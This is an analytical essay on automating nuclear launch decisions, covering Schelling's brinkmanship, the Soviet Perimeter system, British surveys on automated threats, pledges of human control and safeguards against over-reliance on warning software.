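A leader's hesitation to follow alarming advice makes nuclear war less likely, but it also makes the leader's nuclear threats less believable. Using nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate would probably ruin the attacker, so the target has reason to doubt that the leader would go through with it. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, questioned whether the United States would sacrifice New York to defend Paris. Soviet leaders were also reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) includes a Soviet general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of his citizens. When the time came to push a button, Brezhnev "trembled"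 and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

Political scientists call this the credibility problem. It is worst for a government that uses nuclear threats to try to take something, because the target can see that the government's survival is not at stake. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded in 2017 that nuclear weapons are of little use beyond self-defence. One of their cases is the 1999 Kargil war, in which Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its arsenal would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

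### A threat that leaves something to chance

Thomas Schelling argued that a leader can threaten a risk of war instead of war itself. He imagined two mountaineers roped together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give way to avoid the danger. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and the resulting contest of nerves is called brinkmanship.

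Suppose the target would lose *c* by giving way and *L* in a nuclear war. If the chance of war is *p*₁ when the target resists and *p*₀ when it gives way, the target is better off giving way when (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* is greater than *c*. If war would be a hundred times as bad as giving way, giving way is better once resisting adds more than one percentage point to the risk of war. This is true even if the target doesn't believe that anyone would choose war. But the side making the threat runs the same risk, so brinkmanship favours whichever side cares more about the dispute or is more willing to gamble.

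Schelling also described a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car wins, unless the other has done the same. Governments can imitate this by making public threats that would be humiliating to drop, keeping weapons on high alert or letting junior officers launch them, but in each case somebody still has to decide to fire.

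Automation would remove most of that remaining choice. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that a computer does not take into account whether a launch is ruinous unless its programmers make it do so. People would still have to build the system and turn it on, and they might keep a way to override it.

A machine that launched when its sensors detected a forbidden act would raise *p*₁, which strengthens the threat. But sensors and software make mistakes, so the machine would also raise *p*₀, the chance of an attack on a target that had complied. That weakens the threat, because complying protects the target less.

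### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the closest known thing to such a machine, a system named Perimeter and often called Dead Hand. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation, not to win disputes. It went on duty in 1985, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*.

Perimeter did nothing until the leadership or the General Staff activated it, presumably in a crisis. It then used sensors for light, radiation, ground shocks and air pressure to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it passed launch authority to duty officers in a deep bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. If these officers gave the order, command missiles would take off and broadcast launch codes to any surviving land-based missiles.

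Accounts differ on how many people Dead Hand involved. Beudot describes three duty officers, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group, wrote in 2009 of a single man with a launch button. Beudot also says that one setting made the system fully automatic, which most other descriptions don't mention. Much of the writing about Dead Hand had no good source, as the blog post *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010) complained. The better evidence comes from former insiders such as Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's defence industry department and described the system in an interview for the Pentagon. The evidence best supports a system that left the last step to officers.

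One insider, the retired missile officer Valery Yarynich, said Perimeter was also insurance against leaders making hasty decisions on unverified information, according to *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, a commentary in The Citizen. A leader who received a doubtful warning could activate Perimeter and wait. If the warning was false, nothing would explode and the system would not act. If it was true and the leaders died, the officers could still retaliate.

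If a warning of attack is as likely to be false as true, a leader who launches at once has a 50% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. A leader who activates Perimeter instead starts one by mistake only if something other than an enemy attack sets off the sensors and cuts the links to the capital, and the officers then approve the launch. But if the attack is real, the leader loses the missiles it destroys on the ground. Britain's handwritten letters to its submarine captains give its leader a similar reason to wait, without relying on sensors.

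Yarynich described Perimeter's purpose, but no Soviet leader is known to have waited because of it. The system also had a weakness that its sensors could not fix, because the officers in the bunker would know little beyond the information it gave them. They would be badly placed to notice that an accident or a single bomb from a third country had caused the explosion.

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which limited its value as a deterrent because a threat can't influence people who don't know about it. In Schelling's game, this is like throwing out the steering wheel where the other driver can't see. Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* had satirized the same mistake in 1964. The secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter's main purpose was to reassure Soviet commanders that they could wait before launching. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, claim that the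 United States did find out and used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly, but they give no date or evidence for this.

Perimeter probably still exists. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, a former senior officer in Russia's missile forces, who said in an interview that it was working and that Russia had improved it. Outsiders can't check this and don't know whether the improvements include AI. Russian politicians no longer avoid the subject. In July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, in one of the posts that led Donald Trump to announce submarine movements.

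North Korea has made a similar threat openly. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces says that if an attack endangers their command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". The law does not make clear whether a machine would launch the weapons or whether officers would do so under existing orders.

### A Russian threat over Estonia

No government is known to have used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz used surveys in Britain to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or use strike aircraft against them, and said Russian sensors could detect either. He did not mention nuclear weapons.

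Participants then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened that, at the first sign of either action, Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In one variant, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected either action. British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that he had turned the system on.

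The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. It dropped a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which made the two variants more alike. The third survey, in October 2024, had 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Each member of the public read one of the two explicit threats, chosen at random, while the MPs read both in random order.

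Explicit threats of either kind were more frightening than the vague one. In the first survey, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the vague warning, compared with 56% if it defied an explicit threat. Support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%. MPs' average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack rose only from about 34% to about 39%.

The effect of automation was less consistent. The table compares the automated threat with the one that left the decision to Putin.

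| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to yield | Fear of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | About 12 points higher | 20% strongly opposed defying Putin, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| Public, 2024 | Higher | Slightly higher, but could be chance | Higher |
| MPs, 2024 | 39.1%, against 38.5% | Support for defying Putin about 9 points lower | 28.2%, against 26.3% |

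If automation makes people more willing to yield by making a threat more believable, belief and willingness to yield should rise together. In the second public survey, only belief clearly rose, while among MPs, only willingness to yield clearly rose. Even in the first survey, greater belief explained only about a quarter of the increase in willingness to yield.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred the safer course. MPs may also have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The surveys did not test either explanation.

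The result for MPs is also fragile. Nine percentage points in a sample of 117 is about ten people. On the full seven-point scale, the difference was 0.18 points, with a *p*-value of about 0.04. That value seems to come from a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.08, which is above the conventional 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

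Members of the public thought automation made an accidental attack more likely, but MPs saw no clear difference. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have more faith in the testing a government would do before using such a system. They also think fear of accidents might help the side making the threat, since the purpose of brinkmanship is to frighten.

The formula above gives a reason to doubt this. The question about accidents measured *p*₀, the risk of nuclear use even if NATO obeyed. In the first survey, automation raised *p*₁ by about 12 points and *p*₀ by slightly more, so obeying Putin would have reduced the risk no more with an automated system than with Putin in control. For MPs, defying Putin added about 12 points to the risk if he kept control and about 11 if the system was automatic. Participants who became more willing to yield were therefore probably not comparing these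 two risks. They may have been horrified by the idea, or hoped that ending the crisis quickly would get the system turned off.

Explicit threats also provoked a backlash among the British public. People saw Russia as more dangerous, and became more willing to raise defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. The automated threat did not add significantly to this, perhaps because opinions had already moved nearly as far as they could. MPs were not asked these questions because YouGov, which ran their survey, limited how many could be included. A leader who made such a threat might get a concession within days but face a better-armed opponent years later.

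The comparison between the two explicit threats is more reliable than the comparison with the vague one, because everyone read the vague warning first and some of the change could come from thinking about the same crisis a second time. The larger problem is that participants were told as a fact that the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove this. An enemy can't tell from outside whether the software works or has a hidden off switch, and would know that any sane leader would want such a switch.

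### An American Dead Hand

Lowther, who taught nuclear strategy, and McGiffin, of the Air Force Institute of Technology, argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles might soon leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They considered three remedies: forces that could absorb a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains; a policy of striking first if intelligence pointed to a coming attack; and missiles close enough to Russia and China to put their leaders under the same time pressure and push them towards arms control. Each had serious drawbacks, so they suggested saving time through automation.

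Lowther and McGiffin proposed that a president decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch. They acknowledged that AI often fails and that there are no practice games of nuclear war to learn from, and said that choosing this remedy was not their main concern.

Unlike Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions, their American system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack. If the imaginary sensor described earlier could order a launch alone, it would start a nuclear war by mistake after about fourteen months on average. Requiring a second sensor to agree would make this far rarer, but only if the two did not fail for the same reason, the kind of error that people caught during the Cold War.

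O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that the new Russian weapons had not changed much. Gliders take longer than ballistic missiles to cross an ocean, cruise missiles had threatened Washington from the sea for decades, and the Poseidon torpedo could not reach STRATCOM, which is inland in Nebraska. He also rejected the comparison with AI that plays the board game Go, because a Go program always knows where the stones are, while in a crisis an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and might destroy some of them. He suggested that a president worried about time could instead have more mobile command posts, an aircraft that can refuel in flight, or letters of instruction aboard submarines, as Britain does.

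O'Brien did not oppose all uses of AI. In 1962 American intelligence photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a base that stored nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software that connected such pictures sooner would help a president without taking over the decision.

In *Salvific User Error*, an article in the April–May 2026 issue of the journal *Survival*, the political scientist Nathan Orlando goes further and argues that human weaknesses help deterrence work. According to RTVI's summary, he draws on Schelling and another early strategist, Bernard Brodie, to argue that deterrence needs time, communication and the ability to reconsider, and that doubt, fear and caution make people use all three. Orlando accepts that the certainty of an automatic response could strengthen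 deterrence, but thinks AI handles unfamiliar situations badly and should not make launch decisions.

Orlando's historical evidence is weaker than his argument, since Stanislav Petrov did report the 1983 alarm and his superiors might well have rejected it anyway. Orlando also complicates his case by conceding that a ban on automated launch probably couldn't be enforced with certainty. He thinks this uncertainty will itself deter, because an attacker can't rule out a response from a machine without a conscience, and he compares it to the "madman theory", in which a leader gains by seeming irrational. But if the suspicion that a government has automated its launch system is enough to deter an attacker, the government could get much of the benefit without building one.

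Support for an American Dead Hand is hard to find even among people who favour a strong nuclear force. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* concludes that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. The US government has also joined others in promising to keep humans in control of these decisions.

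Governments that fear a disarming strike are probably more tempted to automate. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confidence nuclear-armed states have in their second strike, the less likely they are to integrate AI in dangerous ways. The wargame on command systems gives this some support, because many teams that feared losing contact with their weapons wanted to automate retaliation. The British surveys suggest a different motive, which could tempt even a state with secure forces. In their scenario, Russia, which has hundreds of warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, turned on the automated system to keep NATO out of Estonia.

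## Which safeguards protect human judgment?

Seven of the nine nuclear powers have promised, in different words, to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons. If they keep those promises, none of them will build the kind of system that Vladimir Putin turns on in the British surveys' scenario. The Arms Control Association lists no such promise from Israel or North Korea.

A promise like this guards against a machine that launches weapons without human approval. Most of the failures described so far happen before a launch, for example when an officer stops checking a reliable program, or a president has eight minutes to decide. Researchers and campaigners have proposed safeguards against those failures, but hardly anyone has tested them on the people who run nuclear forces.

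### Promises of human control

The promises differ in how much they cover.

| Who promised | When | What people would control |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States | August 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| China and the United States | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
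| Russia | May 2026 | The nuclear field in general, where human judgment plays a "decisive role" |
| United States | May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |

Pakistan has said that it supports the principle. The wording about informing a decision is the most demanding, because warning systems and intelligence software inform decisions. Read strictly, it would require a person to vouch for every assessment that reaches the president. The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping would let a machine do everything except make the decision. In its defence act for 2025, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's order, a principle that would apply to the missile crews.

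No government has explained what would count as breaking its promise. According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 there were no agreed definitions and the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle into practice. In December 2024, Russia objected to writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. The legal point is reasonable, but leaving the terms out lets Russia judge its own compliance.

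AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* raises a different doubt about promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Leaders, especially authoritarian ones, don't want to give up that control, so the promise may forbid something they would never do. But Perimeter and North Korea's law on automatic retaliation suggest that some governments will come fairly close to giving it up if they fear that their leaders could die in a first strike. The promise is therefore worth having, but nobody can verify it. Similarly, when Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in January 1994 to stop aiming long-range missiles at each other's countries, neither could check that the other had complied, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes.

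### Votes and talks

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The resolution isn't legally binding. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, and urges nuclear states to publish policies promising that AI in these systems will never initiate a decision on nuclear use.

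None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. Pakistan thought it too narrow, because AI also creates nuclear risks outside the command systems.

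These votes are poor evidence that anyone plans to automate a launch, since several governments that voted no had already made a similar promise. They seem to have objected to other countries setting the terms. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one a year earlier. American diplomats said the new resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

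Little changed in 2026. In May the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. In June governments met in Geneva for the first UN consultation on military AI, which Kimball called inconclusive. The same month Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable and respecting the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). In September, Axios reported, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents. The dialogue and the channel might give the two governments a place to explain what their 2024 statement means.

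In November a UN conference on autonomous weapons, mostly conventional ones, agreed only to hold more talks over the next two years. About 100 countries had wanted rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). At another UN conference in December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. None of the nine nuclear states attended, The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports.

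### Approval without judgment

The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop requires an operator to select and authorise each target, but not to have any information beyond what the machine supplies. The Patriot operators who confirmed a wrong identification in 2003 met this definition.

*Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) gives a more extreme example from Gaza, where the Israeli army used a program called Lavender to generate lists of people to kill. Officers reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds on a name, just long enough to confirm that the target was male. The account comes from six unnamed intelligence officers and remains largely unverified. If it is accurate, a person approved every strike but exercised very little judgment.

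An organisation could test whether human approval works as a check by inserting wrong recommendations into an exercise and counting how many the approver stops. If the approver stops none, the approval adds nothing to safety.

*AI and Nuclear Command*, published in Arms Control Today in November 2026, argues that security agreements between states should turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Kimball had suggested some such safeguards in July. Early-warning software would have no physical connection to launch authority. AI would not choose targets for nuclear war plans, or for new strikes once nuclear weapons had been used. Command systems would contain automatic "firebreaks" that block any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. Governments would regularly report on the AI in their systems to a standing group of experts.

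Cutting the physical connection would stop faulty warning software from launching anything, but a frightened president could still believe its false alarm. The ban on choosing targets deals with that problem more directly, since software could no longer shape the list of strikes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, published on former US arms control official Christopher Ford's website, New Paradigms Forum, argues against such a ban. A president with only minutes to decide can't weigh much, and a good tool might let him compare the military effects and civilian deaths of several options more carefully. Nobody has published a test of such a tool. A rule that limits it to describing options from existing plans, written by people, would keep some of the benefit.

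Verification is hard here too, because a rival could confirm that two systems are physically separate only by sending inspectors into a command centre. States can therefore adopt the firebreaks more easily on their own than by treaty.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent inspection of a country's nuclear weapons and the systems around them, meant to find ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. It is well suited to finding faults that no single office would notice, such as the one that let test software reach NORAD's live display in 1979.

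The American precedent dates from 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney appointed a panel under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. Bruce Blair later wrote that the investigation had found an electronic back door into the radio network that carries launch orders to submarines. An outsider might have been able to insert an order through it, and the Navy changed how crews check incoming orders. Most of the panel's work is still secret, so the public must rely on accounts like his. If Blair was right, one review found a fault that years of ordinary inspections had missed. Congress required a new independent review in a law passed in December 2021, but the government has published little about the result.

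The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct such reviews with AI in mind. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test it thoroughly, but neither assumption is safe for AI. The people who build the most advanced models also generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models. To conduct a review, a government would at least have to list where it uses AI.

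A review held every ten years covers only one version of software that may change every month. A government can't reassure a rival with findings it keeps secret, but publishing them shows an enemy where to attack. The government under review also decides what to fix.

The European Leadership Network's *From Risk to Reduction* lists workshops on fail-safe reviews with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. These show interest among experts there, but don't commit any government. In 2024 Belén Bianco and Rishi Paul wrote a Guardrails and Self-Assessment Framework for the same network. It covers the use of new technologies in nuclear command, and a state can adopt its measures on its own. It also considers these technologies in combination, which few other frameworks do. But a state that assesses itself may be lenient, and the network does not name any government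 that has adopted the framework. The network planned its simulation partly to test the framework, but the workshop described earlier was not a controlled test.

### Practising with a machine that is wrong

Warning officers could train with software that sometimes gives bad advice, so that they keep checking it. In an experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008), 24 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the program make mistakes in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though the researchers thought such training might not remove the risk of over-reliance. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it. The West Point cadets' better record suggests that some kind of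 preparation may help.

Airports use a version of this method every day. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage, and the screener has to find them. A missile warning centre can't safely copy this, because a simulated attack on a live screen is what went wrong in 1979. Officers have to practise on separate equipment, where they know they are in an exercise and are probably more alert than on an ordinary night.

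The training could also teach officers to ignore the software if they only ever see it fail, a problem that Tao's student experiment could not rule out. The exercises would need to include cases in which the software correctly warns of danger while everything else looks calm.

### Dissent and doubt

McDermott's remedies for overconfidence include asking people to explain why they might be wrong and appointing a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the group. She warns that groups often win the devil's advocate over or leave that person out of the meeting, as Jimmy Carter did with Cyrus Vance. Israel's military intelligence set up a unit for this purpose after the surprise attack of 1973, and it still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in 2023. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), people who really disagreed led their groups to think of more and better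 ideas than people who were only playing the part.

During a nuclear alert, assigned dissent would probably be useful only in a narrow form. One officer on the call could have the standing task of giving the president the strongest argument that the alarm is false. This might take a minute, and an officer who does it in every exercise would not need courage to do it in a crisis. But after a hundred exercises, it could also become a ritual that nobody listens to. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement.

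Software could also show how confident it is in its advice. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave pilots in a simulator a program that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Pilots who could see the program's confidence rise and fall handled its mistakes better and stalled less often. But this works only if the confidence figures are accurate, and the missile-recognition program that Lin describes was 90% confident in its wrong answers.

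Having a program explain its advice is a risky safeguard. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a program's advice whether it was right or wrong. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that making people think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the machine's, reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though participants liked it less. A warning officer could likewise record a judgment from the raw satellite and radar data before seeing the software's assessment. This would take some extra seconds but preserve an opinion that the software had not influenced.

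### Decision-making as a skill

McDermott argues that good decision-making is a skill that leaders can learn. She proposes checklists that would guide the process without dictating the choice. Before authorising a launch, a leader would have to answer questions such as "What are your critical values?", look for evidence against the preferred view and compare predictions for each option. Leaders and advisers would rehearse this until it felt familiar, perhaps in simulations that AI helps to run. She suggests that even a personalist ruler might accept it, because it would help him decide while leaving the decision to him.

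Her main evidence is the claim that checklists in American hospitals saved more than 100,000 lives a year. That figure comes from a campaign that introduced several medical practices at once, and critics have questioned how much of the improvement the campaign caused. Studies of surgical checklists have had mixed results. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that began using one. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant change in deaths when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists. Perhaps the staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing much else, which could also happen in a command centre.

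There is better evidence that people can learn to judge probabilities. In a long forecasting tournament on world events, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that an hour or less of training made forecasts about 6 to 11% more accurate. Those participants later learned whether their forecasts were right, as weather forecasters do. A president could practise on ordinary foreign policy questions, but no one knows whether the skill would carry over to an eight-minute alert.

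Exercises can change what leaders believe even if they don't improve those leaders' skills. Rautenbach describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a nuclear exchange. It shocked the participants and contributed to a shift in US policy away from the idea that governments could control nuclear escalation. A single game reflects its designers' assumptions, so Rautenbach wants many simpler games that vary one factor, such as whether the players have AI advice.

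Presidents seldom play themselves in nuclear exercises. In a 1982 exercise called Ivy League, Ronald Reagan watched while a former secretary of state, William Rogers, acted as president. There is some reason for presidents to sit out, because taking part shows everyone in the room what they might do. But officers then gain experience with every part of the chain of command except the president, who makes the decision. McDermott expects personalist rulers, who need such practice most, to be the least willing to spend time on it.

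### Removing the deadline

All these measures help people think under pressure. A government can also reduce the pressure, mainly by making sure it doesn't have to launch quickly.

Forces that can survive an attack protect human judgment most directly, and Britain and France already depend on them. They are expensive, and rivals may see more submarines or mobile missiles as a threat. A harder problem is that each side is safer from a hasty launch if the other trusts its own ability to retaliate, so Washington would have to accept that China, and perhaps North Korea, will always be able to hit American cities. Many American planners instead want to be able to limit that damage by destroying the enemy's weapons first. That aim conflicts with leaving rivals confident in their forces, and new sensors and missile defences make it more tempting.

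If nuclear states dropped launch on warning, a president would no longer have to decide within minutes of an alarm, and the change would require no new weapons. People would know an alarm was false when nothing exploded. Kimball wants all nuclear states to move away from prompt retaliation, and since 1998 India has sponsored a UN resolution that calls for taking weapons off high alert.

The main objection to a promise to wait is that it would weaken deterrence. An attacker has less reason to strike silos that might be empty when its warheads arrive, and the promise would remove that doubt. The loss looks modest for the United States. Russia would probably aim two warheads at each silo, so destroying 400 missiles that carry one warhead each would use up 800 of its roughly 1,700 deployed long-range warheads and still leave the American submarines. Russia and China would give up more by waiting.

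A president who can still retaliate later should also require strong evidence before launching. If starting a nuclear war by mistake would be twenty times as bad as losing the silo missiles unused, launching makes sense only when the attack is more than about 95% likely to be real. Even in a severe crisis, an alarm from the hypothetical sensor described earlier would indicate only a 91% chance of a real attack.

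The effects depend largely on whether a government announces the change. If Washington quietly decided to wait, it would avoid launching by mistake and leave an attacker uncertain about its response. A public promise would also calm Moscow if Russian officers believed it, but it would remove that uncertainty. Barack Obama's 2013 guidance was a partial step, made public, that told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launching under attack in its plans while keeping the ability to do so.

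Some proposals go further and would remove warheads from missiles or disable the missiles so that launching takes hours or days. But in a crisis, each side might rush to restore its weapons first, and the other could mistake this for preparations to attack. One encouraging case came in September 1991, when George H. W. Bush took bombers and 450 older missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded within about a week by taking some 500 missiles off alert. Neither exploited the other's restraint, but the Cold War was ending and the Soviet Union dissolved within months.

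Kimball also wants governments to declare that nuclear weapons exist solely to deter nuclear attack. In October 2026 India said it was ready to make its no-first-use promise a legal agreement, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The Biden administration considered such a declaration in 2022 and judged the risk unacceptable. Several American allies count on the threat of first use to deter a conventional invasion. A declaration would also do little to help a president who believes that enemy missiles are already in the air.

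Hotlines let leaders ask each other what is happening. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and in 1963 the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War in 1967, Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet leadership that the American aircraft flying towards the area were only going to investigate. A secure line also helps protect against impostors like the one who telephoned Pakistan's president in 2008.

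A hotline call could provide information that sensors can't, such as an admission of an accident, but it could not settle whether an attack was real, because an enemy can lie. The more common problem is that people don't use the line. After India fired a missile by accident in 2022, Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. On 10 May 2025 Pakistan's head of military operations did call his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon.
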